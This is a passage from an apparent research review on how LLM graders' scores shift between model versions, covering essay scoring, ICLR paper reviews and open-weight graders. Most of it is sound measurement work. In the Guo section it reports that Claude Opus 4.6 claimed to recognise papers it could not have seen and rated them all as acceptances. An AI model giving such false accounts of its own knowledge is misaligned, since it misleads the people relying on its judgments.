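| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −127 → −147 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 → −23 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
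| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 | +30 → −40 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

The Sonnet line first became more lenient and then much harsher, so a school couldn't have predicted the second change from the first. If a school scored a class's essays with Sonnet 4.5 one term and Sonnet 4.6 the next, the class would appear to have declined by 133 points even if the writing hadn't changed.

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while QWK stays within 0.02 of its old value. None of the five pairs met that condition, and in four of them QWK clearly changed. Someone who regularly checked QWK against human scores might therefore have noticed a change.

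The prediction would have been much more accurate for correlation, which stayed level or rose slightly in every version pair, including the change to Sonnet 4.6, where QWK fell by 0.11. A school that monitored only correlation might have mistaken that upgrade for a small improvement.

QWK can also miss a large shift in scores, as the Llama pair shows. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the humans and Llama 4 averaged 40 below them. Because the two were about equally far from the human average, QWK hardly changed, even though a class's average would have dropped 71 points. The interval for the change in QWK was too wide to prove that QWK stayed the same, but this is close to the silent drift that Sunkavalli had in mind.

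A published shift for one exam is also a poor guide to how the same upgrade will change scores on another. Sonnet 4.6 was more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 on the English essays, by an average of 3% of the score range, but 13% harsher on the Portuguese ones. Llama 4 was more lenient than its predecessor on two English sets and harsher on the other two. Only Nova 2 Lite was clearly more lenient in both languages.

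The study also can't show what caused the shifts. Bedrock supplies both the weights and the software that runs the models, and several of the model names could point to different versions over time. To separate the effects of the weights from those of the software, someone would have to run fixed open-weight models on software they control. The combined effect matters to a teacher, but a school using the same model through another service might get a different shift.

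### The model that disappeared

To catch unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every model score a separate set of 12 essays at temperature 0 at several points during data collection. Sonnet 4 refused all 12 requests in one of these checks. It had finished scoring the Portuguese essays but not the English ones, so the English results cover eleven models.

Amazon had restricted access because the model was due for retirement. AWS's *Model lifecycle* states that existing customers may lose access to a model at this stage if they don't use it for 15 days. Amazon then removed Sonnet 4 from Bedrock on October 14, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*. Nobody can now repeat the first version comparison there, although Sunkavalli's saved responses remain available.

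The inactivity rule is a particular problem for essay scoring, which tends to happen in bursts. A department that scores essays once a term could lose access to the old model before comparing it with the new one. If the department has saved the old model's scores for a fixed set of essays, it can still make the comparison.

### Correcting scores with 10 to 100 human-scored essays

Sunkavalli tried three corrections on the Portuguese essays. An offset adds the same number of points to every score, as in the method Kucia and colleagues proposed. A linear correction also multiplies the scores by a constant. Equipercentile mapping matches ranks, so an essay at the 80th percentile of the model's scores gets the human score at the 80th percentile. The table shows the average error across the models on essays not used to fit the correction.

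| Correction | Human-scored essays | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays seem to give most of the benefit, but using so few is risky for a single class. After the average error is removed, the models' errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of about 160 points, so the 95% margin on an offset estimated from 10 essays is about 100 points either way. The margin is 57 points with 30 essays and 31 with 100. The table averages the error over many random choices of essays, but a teacher chooses once and applies the same error in the offset to every student.

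More essays won't remove the remaining error, which depends on how well the models rank the work. With an average correlation of 0.515 and a human standard deviation of 180, the smallest error that any linear correction can achieve is:

180 × √(1 − 0.515²) ≈ 154

Sunkavalli got exactly this result. But the correction that minimises the error also compresses the scores further, to a spread of about 93 points, roughly half the human spread.

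Equipercentile mapping restores the full spread but has a larger error, 178. Even with unlimited essays, scores with the same average and spread as the human ones would have an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177. Sunkavalli attributes the larger error to overfitting, or following chance features of the 100 essays too closely, but this can explain very little of the 178. The school has to choose between smaller errors on average and a realistic number of very high and very low scores.

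Other studies also find that simple corrections soon stop improving. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a linear correction with 100 examples removed nearly all of a model's 0.71-point leniency, but more examples stopped helping well before 1,500. At 1,500, a more flexible method did better. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so this shows only that one model's scale can be matched to another's.

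Rangel and Davalos got much closer to human raters by adding essay length. Combining length with the scores of their three best models gave a QWK of 0.72 with 25 human-scored essays and 0.76 with 100. But they advise against using length for consequential decisions, because it rewards students for writing more. When they fitted the method on six essay questions and applied it to a seventh, QWK averaged 0.74, though on one question the method did worse than the best uncorrected model.

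Sunkavalli also simulated the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 with a separate offset for each version. With 100 essays, the offsets reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, though any single school could expect an error of up to about 13 points. This margin is narrower than the 31 points above because both versions score the same essays, so most of the error in the human scores cancels out.

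### A pass mark at 600

Sunkavalli also tested how severity would affect results at a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, using Nova Lite, the harshest of the low-cost models.

| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Offset from 100 essays | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear correction from 100 essays | 10% | 16% | 26% |

These are percentages of all essays. Before correction, Nova Lite misclassified more essays than passing every essay would have. At least 56% of the essays had passing human scores, so passing them all would have misclassified at most 44%.

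The offset works like lowering Nova Lite's pass mark from 600 to about 452. Most of the good essays that would otherwise fail now pass, but so do more weak ones. Marinho and colleagues found that 600 was also the most common total in their collection, at 13% of essays, so a small scoring error can change whether any of those essays passes.

Some of the 26% must come from mistakes in the human scores, which the study can't measure for these essays. The English essays give a fairer comparison. The pass mark on the first set was 4 out of 6, with the second rater's scores as the standard. The uncorrected models wrongly failed 11% to 86% of all essays (median 66%), while the other trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

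Sunkavalli concludes that none of these models should make pass or fail decisions without human help, even after correction. Nova Lite had the lowest correlation with human scores, so another model might do somewhat better after correction. But no model's correlation exceeded 0.56, so even that model would probably misclassify many essays near the pass mark.

### A monitor with 20 essays

To detect a version change, Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same essays and applied a paired t-test, which compares the average change with its random variation:

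t = average change ÷ (standard deviation of the changes ÷ √number of essays)

With 20 essays, a shift is significant at the usual 5% level if t is above about 2.1 or below about −2.1. The standard deviation of the changes ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five pairs. The 133-point drop from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 gives a t of −5.7 even with the largest standard deviation. The 19-point drop between the Opus versions gives only −1.8 with the smallest.

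In simulations, a test with 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the Opus shift took about 100 essays. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time, as intended. Each version scored every essay three times, so a teacher who has the model score each essay only once would need somewhat more essays for the same reliability.

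This test needs only the old version's saved scores, not human scores. It is also much faster than Li's continuous monitor, which typically needed hundreds of new responses, although Li was trying to detect a smaller shift at an unknown time. After an alarm, human scores are needed to decide whether the new version is better and to correct it.

Like Li's monitor, this test measures only the average. In Rangel and Davalos's study, GLM-5.2's scores were on average 0.10 points above the human average and those of its successor, GLM-5.3, were 0.11 above it, but QWK fell from 0.60 to 0.50. A monitor of severity would almost certainly have missed this drop, and it could also miss the changes in essay order described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026).

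Checking QWK on human-scored essays can detect that kind of change, but it needs more essays. Sunkavalli tested this check on the change to Sonnet 4.6, where QWK fell by about as much as it did for GLM. The check flagged the change 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50.

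## Twenty models reviewing the same conference submissions

In Sunkavalli's audit, new versions shifted essay scores in both directions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, ran a similar test on research papers and found that every large shift was downward. The rubric was the official review form of the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Twenty models filled in the form for papers still under review at the conference.

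### The review form and the papers

An ICLR reviewer writes a summary, lists strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives sub-scores from 1 to 3 for presentation, informativeness and soundness. The overall rating is 1 (clear rejection), 2 (weak rejection), 3 (weak acceptance) or 4 (clear acceptance). The form has no other guidance for the overall rating, so the reviewer has to know what the conference usually accepts. A school rubric would normally describe the work that earns a 3.

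Guo's prompt contained the form but no sample papers or reviews. In a calibration sentence, Guo told the model that most submissions are not accepted and that it should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. In answer to a follow-up question, each model estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions, from 0 (weakest) to 100 (strongest).

The main measure is the accept share, the proportion of papers that a model rated 3 or 4. Guo used several sets of papers:

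| Set | Papers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 24 ICLR 2027 submissions, eight each with low, middling and high human ratings | All twenty models |
| Second batch | 119 more submissions, drawn from four bands of human ratings | Comparison with human reviewers, and version comparisons on up to 60 papers |
| Random sample | 1,000 submissions | Two GPT models on all of them, two Claude Opus versions on the first 200, two Gemini models on the first 60 |
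| Award papers | 24 prizewinners from 2025 and 2026 conferences | Whether models recognise outstanding work |
| Decided papers | 40 papers from ICLR 2026 | Comparison with known decisions |

Eight of the models came from OpenAI, four from Google and eight from Anthropic, all released between February and November 2026. Guo used one reasoning-effort setting for each company's models, with one exception. The settings differed between companies, so it is more reliable to compare versions from the same company than models from different companies.

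The models reviewed only submissions with a public preprint, which made up 29% of those Guo tried to match. Submissions with preprints had somewhat higher human ratings, averaging 2.19 against 2.01 in the random search. The models read the preprint's main text, which may differ in places from the version the human reviewers saw. Leaving out the references and appendices made little difference, since three models gave the same rating to 67 of 68 papers when given the full text.

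### Papers with no decision to remember

A model that has memorized the human decision on a paper can match it without evaluating the paper. To avoid this, Guo turned off web access and ran the reviews from November 8 to 15, 2026, after the first human reviews had come out but before any decisions.

When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, it recognised 28 and named the correct first author all 27 times it gave a name. It recognised none of 20 invented titles. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 of the 60 and got every first author right. The two GPT models in this test recognised none of the 60, so a benchmark built on decided papers could favour some companies' models over others.

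Opus 4.6 recognised only one of the 60 titles, but 11 of its reviews of decided papers included a claim to know the paper. It rated all 11 as acceptances, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that had been withdrawn. Guo expected about five acceptances, based on the model's ratings of similar papers without such a claim.

Memory is a poor explanation for this, because Opus 4.6 also claimed to recognise 19 undecided submissions, all first posted three to nine months after its release. The output format may be partly responsible. The model had to give its rating before saying whether it recognised the paper, and having just praised a paper may have made it more likely to call it familiar. When Guo excluded all reviews in which a model claimed to recognise the paper, the version comparisons changed by at most one point.

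### From 82% to 12%

Here are the accept shares on the main sample. Human reviewers gave these papers a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews.

| Models, in order of release | Accept share |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 → 4.8 → 5 → 5.5 | 82% → 46% → 54% → 17% → 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → Gemini 4 Argon → Carbon → Hydrogen | 79% → 33% → 8% → 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% → 29% → 4% |
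| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-6.1 Terra | 8% → 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | 0% → 0% |

Of the 22 papers with valid reviews from both Opus 4.6 and 5.5, 15 went from acceptance under 4.6 to rejection under 5.5, and none went the other way. Random variation can't account for this, because when Guo ran both versions again, each changed its decision on only one paper.

With so few papers, the exact size of the fall is uncertain, and the random sample gives a better estimate. Guo wrote the plan for that test before reviewing its papers and defined success as a fall of at least 25 points. On 183 papers, the accept share fell 52 points, from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell 53 points, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Again, no paper moved up in either comparison.

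Guo timestamped the plans in the Bitcoin blockchain, which is better evidence of their dates than the private version history that Sunkavalli relied on.

The Opus line became harsher in two big steps, at 4.7 and at 5. The rise from 4.7 to 4.8 came from three papers moving up and one moving down, which could easily be chance. All three Gemini comparisons use Gemini 3.8 Flash as the baseline, so they show one lenient model followed by three harsher ones. If the Gemini 4 models are also larger than Flash, some of the difference may come from size rather than generation.

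OpenAI's models were all harsh, accepting 0% to 29% of the papers. Their largest change between versions was the 25-point drop from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week apart. A conference that switched to the new version mid-review would have gone from accepting seven of the 24 papers to one.

Luna's two versions put the papers in almost unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of only 0.10 between their percentile estimates. Neither version ever gave a 3, so the accept share stayed at 0% and couldn't show this difference.

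Models also differ widely in severity when they review papers from other fields. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them and another for 100%.

### Two ratings out of four

The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews of the main sample, compared with 60 of 72 for human reviewers. This extreme score compression helps explain why the accept share moved so far. When nearly every rating is one of two neighbouring numbers, any general change in severity moves papers across the line between them.

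The change in Opus was smaller on the four-point scale itself. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to 18 of 22 papers, and Opus 5.5 gave a 2 to 21 of 24, so the average rating fell from about 2.8 to 2.1.

The percentile estimates show how two moderate changes added up. Each version had a single cut-off between the papers it rated 3 and those it rated 2.

| | Median percentile | Rated 3 above |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 55 | 42.5 |
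| Opus 5.5 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 56.5 | 62.5 |

Opus 5.5 placed the typical paper 10 percentile points lower than Opus 4.6 did and set its bar 10 points higher, so the typical paper went from 12.5 points above the bar to 7.5 points below it. In the Gemini pair, the bar hardly moved, and the typical paper fell relative to it because of lower percentiles.

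Even award papers usually got one of the two middle ratings, 1 or 2. GPT-6.1 Sol gave these ratings to 16 of the 20 award papers it didn't recognise, and Opus 5.5 gave them to 7 of 12. GPT-6.1 Sol's median percentile was 56.5 for both award papers and the main sample. Gemini 4 Argon did much better, with medians of 77 for award papers and 58 for the main sample.

### Telling the model that 30% are accepted

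As a possible remedy, Guo replaced the calibration sentence with a statement that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and an instruction to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30%. In other tests, Guo removed the calibration sentence or substituted a single line for the system prompt of Claude Code, the Anthropic program used to run the Claude models.

| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap on the same papers |
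|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 12% | 68 points |
| No calibration sentence | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| Stated 30% acceptance rate | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 |

Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers after being told to accept about 30%. The sample was a little stronger than the average submission, but human reviewers gave the same papers a 3 or 4 only 31% of the time, so the strength of the sample can't explain the high acceptance rate.

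The instruction is hard to follow because the model reviews each paper in a separate conversation and can't count how many 3s it has already given. It has to judge where the paper ranks among thousands it hasn't seen, then apply a cut-off at the 70th percentile. Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.6's cut-off was near the 42nd percentile. A person would struggle too, but could notice that something was wrong after accepting ten papers in a row.

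The models responded to instructions about severity. Removing the calibration sentence raised the accept share of both Opus versions and both Gemini models by 8 to 21 percentage points. But such a sentence does little to close the gap between old and new versions, because it moves both in the same direction.

The prompts OpRaise chose for university essays also stated a distribution, but the team had tested them against human marks. Guo's result is a reason to repeat that testing for each model version.

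Changing only the system prompt lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate by 25 percentage points but changed none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. So a change to hidden instructions that doesn't affect one version's scores could noticeably shift another's.

### Swapping critiques between versions

One version might be harsher than another because it finds more faults in a paper or because it treats the same faults as more serious. To separate these explanations, Guo removed every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection from the reviews that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had written of the same 22 papers. Each version then rated both sets of edited reviews in fresh conversations, first without the paper and later with it.

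The table shows how often each version gave a 3 or 4:

| Critique by | Rated by Opus 4.6, no paper | Rated by Opus 5.5, no paper | Rated by Opus 4.6, with paper | Rated by Opus 5.5, with paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 36% | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% | 14% | 14% |

In the original reviews of these papers, the accept share was 82% for Opus 4.6 and 14% for Opus 5.5. Guo divides that 68-point fall into three parts. Without the paper, the calculation goes like this:

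1. **Critique:** Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 critique lowered the accept share from 36% to 0% when Opus 4.6 did the rating, and from 64% to 7% when Opus 5.5 did. The average change is −47 points.
2. **Scorer:** Having Opus 5.5 rate the same critique instead of Opus 4.6 raised the accept share from 36% to 64% for one set of critiques and from 0% to 7% for the other. The average change is +17 points.
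3. **Verdict:** Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the papers in its own reviews but only 36% when it rated its own critiques, a difference of 46 points. For Opus 5.5 the difference was 7 points, from 14% to 7%. The change between versions is −39 points.

The three parts add up to the total fall by definition, apart from rounding, so this is not evidence that the division is right.

Repeating the calculation with the paper visible gives a different division:

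| Part of the change | Without the paper | With the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | −47 | −36 |
| Scorer | +17 | −14 |
| Verdict | −39 | −18 |
| Total | −68 | −68 |

The critique remains the largest part whether or not the scorer also has the paper, but the scorer part changes direction. Opus 5.5 was the more generous scorer when it had only the critique, but the harsher one when it also had the paper.

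This is probably because a scorer without the paper has to score as if the critique covers everything important. Opus 4.6 writes shorter critiques than Opus 5.5, so to Opus 5.5 they may look like reports on fairly sound papers. When Opus 5.5 also has the paper, it can find faults that the critique missed. Opus 4.6 scored more favourably with the paper, perhaps because the paper had strengths that the critique left out. Guo didn't test these explanations directly.

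The verdict part also shrinks when the scorer has the paper, so much of the apparent generosity in Opus 4.6's own reviews came from having read the paper rather than from a separate habit of adding leniency at the end.

These results matter for a recent proposal to have a model score the comments that human reviewers write and flag reviewers whose ratings don't fit their comments. If the model saw only the comments, replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 would make the scoring more lenient, although Opus 5.5 is much harsher when it reviews papers itself.

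### More faults, or harsher words

The effect of the critique doesn't depend on a version favouring its own writing. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the critiques of all 79 papers that both Opus versions had reviewed in the main sample and second batch. It accepted 35% to 38% of the papers based on Opus 4.6's critiques and 1% based on Opus 5.5's.

Tone explains some of this effect. It shrank from 35 points to 24 when another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, keeping each technical point but dropping words such as "serious" and "minor".

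Most of the rest probably reflects the number of weaknesses listed. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. At those rates, Opus 5.5 listed about 22 supported weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 about 10.

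So the later version seems to find faults more thoroughly without being much less accurate. But a model checked the weaknesses, and it judged only whether each one was present, not whether it mattered. Twenty-two small problems can be a weaker reason to reject a paper than one fatal mistake, so a rating that falls as the list grows would penalise a paper for having a thorough reviewer.

The same thing could happen with essays when the prompt asks for an explanation before the score. A new model version that lists more errors would predict the score from a more negative text, even with the same rubric and essay.

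Guo found a similar pattern in the Gemini pair, where the critique accounted for 51 of the 71 points. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the critique seemed to have almost no effect without the paper (4 points) but a larger one with it (21 points). Both versions rejected nearly every paper when they saw only the critique, which left little room for a difference.

### Rankings, and how well humans agree

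Opus 4.6 and 5.5 agreed much more on which papers were stronger than on which to accept. On 57 papers from the second batch, the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points, but their percentile estimates had a rank correlation of 0.73.

That is still lower than the correlation between two runs of the same version, which was 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. The new version therefore changed the order of the papers, but much less than it changed the ratings. Other model lines were less stable, with correlations between versions of 0.40 for Terra and 0.10 for Luna.

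The percentiles also contain information that the ratings lose. On the decided ICLR 2026 papers, Guo measured how often a model ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one, counting ties as half, so chance is 50%. GPT-6 Astra scored 51% with its ratings and 72% with its percentiles. A model that gives almost everything a 2 may still be able to tell better papers from worse ones, and a user can get that ranking by asking for a finer scale.

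Human reviewers agree only weakly with each other, which makes them a low standard for comparison. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two. The coarse scale contributes to this, since over half of all ratings were a 2. The task is also harder to standardise than essay scoring. In a post on submission policies, ICLR says that reviewers judge a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective, and its significance, which is "entirely subjective".

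The best models may agree with human reviewers better than a third human does:

| Model | Papers | Model with two humans | Third human with the same two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The 95% intervals for these differences all include zero, but barely. The models also scored on a 101-value scale, while the human had only four values. When Guo reduced the models' percentiles to four levels, their advantage stayed about the same, and the interval for Opus 5.5 no longer included zero.

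Some of the "human" reviews may also contain AI writing. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help from AI tools, but reviewers who use them for any part of a review must disclose it and submit their original assessment. If some reviewers relied on a model more heavily than that, models in general would look closer to humans.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) found that individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. But the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', and a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Adding models therefore helps less than adding people, much as OpRaise found when it combined three models' marks for university essays.

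### Which version used the form as intended

By accept share alone, Opus 5.5 was closer to the human reviewers than Opus 4.6. On the main sample, Opus 5.5's share was 19 points below the human reviewers' share, and Opus 4.6's was 51 points above it. Opus 4.7, the version between them, was 15 points above. The closest models were Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Sol, with accept shares of 33% and 29%.

But a model can accept the right number of papers and still choose the wrong ones. Argon and GPT-6 Sol both had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings, compared with 0.44 for Opus 4.6 and 0.43 for Opus 5.5. With 24 papers, these differences are too small to show which model ranked best, but they don't suggest that the models with the best accept shares had the best judgment.

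On the second batch, Guo also measured how well the Opus ratings separated papers that humans rated highly from the rest. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups and is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.61 for Opus 4.6 and 0.67 for Opus 5.5. Humans rated only 12 of those papers highly, so one or two papers could have produced the difference.

None of the models used the whole four-point scale, and Opus 5.5 was no better than Opus 4.6 in this respect. The scale is meant to distinguish a clear rejection from a borderline one, and the human reviewers gave a 1 or a 4 about a fifth of the time.

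The case for Opus 5.5 is stronger if the form is mainly meant to tell authors what is wrong with their papers, because it found about twice as many supported weaknesses. But the models are inconsistent in judging how much those weaknesses matter. For one prizewinning paper, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Argon and Opus 5.5 all pointed out the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2, respectively. Guo recommends using models to find possible problems and rank papers, while people decide how serious the problems are.

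ICLR requires reviewers to write their own assessment, which no model version can supply. It says that the conference and the authors are much more interested in a reviewer's unedited thoughts than in a model's.

### Accepting each version's top 30%

Since the order of the papers changed less between versions than the ratings did, Guo tried accepting the 30% of papers that each version ranked highest, whatever their ratings. The two Opus versions then agreed on 46.5 of 56 papers (the half comes from averaging over ties), up from 32 when the ratings were used. The Gemini pair agreed on 50 of 60, up from 27.

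This made the versions more consistent with each other, but not clearly more accurate. Balanced accuracy against the human ratings changed by between −0.07 and +0.03, and every interval included zero.

The method also requires a batch of papers, because one paper has no top 30%. If a school used it to pass the same share of students every year, a stronger class would get no more passes than a weaker one.

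### Decisions on December 16

All of the comparisons on undecided papers rely on the first human reviews, which agree poorly with each other. A better test will be possible after ICLR announces its final decisions, which it plans to do on December 16, 2026. Guo has already specified the analysis, which includes testing whether the models' percentiles predict acceptance as well as a single human reviewer's first rating does, and whether the top-30% method makes the accept and reject choices more accurate.

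The human reviewer has an advantage in the first of these tests, because the conference uses that reviewer's rating in its decision. Authors can also answer criticisms during the discussion period, and the models were not given those answers. A model that matched one reviewer would therefore have done rather well.

The important test for version change compares how well Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 predict the decisions on the random sample. If they predict equally well, the fall from 62% to 10% was mostly a change in severity, which a new cut-off could correct. If Opus 5.5 predicts better, its longer lists of faults probably contain information missing from Opus 4.6's. Guo will count the versions as equal if their chances of ranking an accepted paper above a rejected one differ by no more than five percentage points. With fewer than 200 papers, random error could be about that large, so the result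 may be inconclusive.

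## Three open-weight graders replaced by their successors

Guo and Sunkavalli both used hosted models, so neither could separate the effects of new weights from the effects of new software. Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang avoided this problem in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They recorded the exact revision of each model's files and kept the prompt, settings and work being graded the same, so only the model version changed.

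They also wanted to know what kind of change a new version makes, because that determines whether a correction can help.

### Research proposals without their results

The three pairs were Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Google's Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 from the French company Mistral. Both Qwen models have 27 billion parameters, and both Mistral models have 24 billion. Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion, so size may explain part of its change.

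The models scored 348 research proposals from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which were based on papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis, planned experiments and stated limitations, and left out the results. The proposals' quality labels come from the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores.

Those reviewers had seen the results, so a grader could reasonably disagree with them about a proposal. Ho and colleagues therefore asked experts to label 327 proposals without seeing the results. Twelve models accepted about 65% of the weak proposals under both sets of labels.

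Zhang and Yang's anchor set had 48 proposals: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed the wider pool, though the main results for Qwen and Gemma use only 220 of them.

### Three ways for scores to change

Zhang and Yang describe a grader with one equation:

score = g(w·z + b)

- z is the list of the grader's assessments of a proposal, such as how sound it is, how strong its evidence is and how new its idea is.
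- w is a list of weights, one per criterion. The expression w·z multiplies each assessment by its weight and adds up the results.
- b is an offset that raises or lowers the total for every proposal by the same amount.
- g turns the total into a score. A higher total always gives a higher score, but the difference can be large or tiny.

A new version can change b, w or g. Suppose a grader has only two criteria, soundness and novelty. The old version gives soundness a weight of 0.75 and novelty 0.25, its offset is zero, and g leaves the total as it is. Here are five invented proposals, with the old scores and three possible sets of new ones:

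| Proposal | Soundness, novelty | Old score | Origin moves | Order changes | Scores stop discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3, 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4, 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 7, 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 8, 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

When the origin moves, b rises from 0 to 1 and every score goes up by a point. Subtracting 1 restores all five.

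The order changes when the two weights swap, so that novelty counts most. The top two proposals were D and E, and are now C and B. The average is still 5 and the scores still run from 3 to 7, so checking only the average and the spread would miss the change.

In general, no formula can calculate the new score from the old score alone. C got a 5 from the old version and a 7 from the new one, but a sixth proposal with a 5 on both criteria would get a 5 from both versions. Zhang and Yang prove that, given enough variety in the proposals, an order-preserving formula exists only if the new weights are proportional to the old ones.

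When g becomes almost flat, every proposal's score rounds to 6, so the scores no longer distinguish between the proposals. This is called a resolution failure. The average rises by one point, as it does when the origin moves, but subtracting 1 gives all five proposals a 5 and doesn't restore the differences between them.

It is doubtful that both versions make the same assessments, z, and differ only in how they use them, as the equation assumes. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the two versions' written reasons for proposals whose score changed by at least a point. The reasons were the same in substance for 46% of these proposals with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. In most of the Gemma and Mistral cases, the new version cited different defects, much as Guo found by swapping critiques between versions. The equation is therefore better for sorting changes than for explaining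 them.

### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

The table gives each shift in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. For Qwen, a third of an SD is about half a point. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement on order, is 1 if both versions put every pair of proposals in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | τ | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
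|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Qwen's shift is clear on both the anchors and the wider pool, but Gemma's is not. Gemma's result on the anchors is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and its interval for the wider pool includes zero. In two places, the appendices even describe Gemma's shift on proposals as lenient.

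Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This looks like an improvement, and Gemma 4 also agreed best with the reviewers about soundness, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. Keeping Gemma 3 to preserve the order of the proposals would mean keeping the worse grader.

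A random selection would replace 70% of the top 30% on average, so Mistral's 59% is not far from chance. But the exact percentages are doubtful, because figures in the appendices imply that 38% changed for Qwen, 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, which would make Gemma's change the largest. Mistral had so many ties that its figure may depend heavily on how the software breaks them. Gemma had far fewer ties, and the paper doesn't explain why its figures for Gemma differ.

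### Is a newer grader stricter?

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that a newer grader will be harsher. It does not always hold, because the newer version of Qwen was more lenient on the anchors, on the wider pool and on submissions from each of the five years. Guo's results on conference papers do fit the assumption.

Mistral's average also rose, but its scores were nearly identical, so the average is not very informative. In later tests on the same anchors, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was more lenient than its cheaper v4-flash. The two DeepSeek models are tiers of the same generation, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of moving to a newer model.

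These are only a few models, and Zhang and Yang don't claim that leniency is typical. The results only mean that nobody should choose a correction in advance by assuming the next version will be harsher.

### Mistral's specific reasons and identical scores

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. A software fault seems unlikely, because the program read all 252 responses checked and their lengths were normal. The written reasons were also specific to each proposal and shared very little wording.

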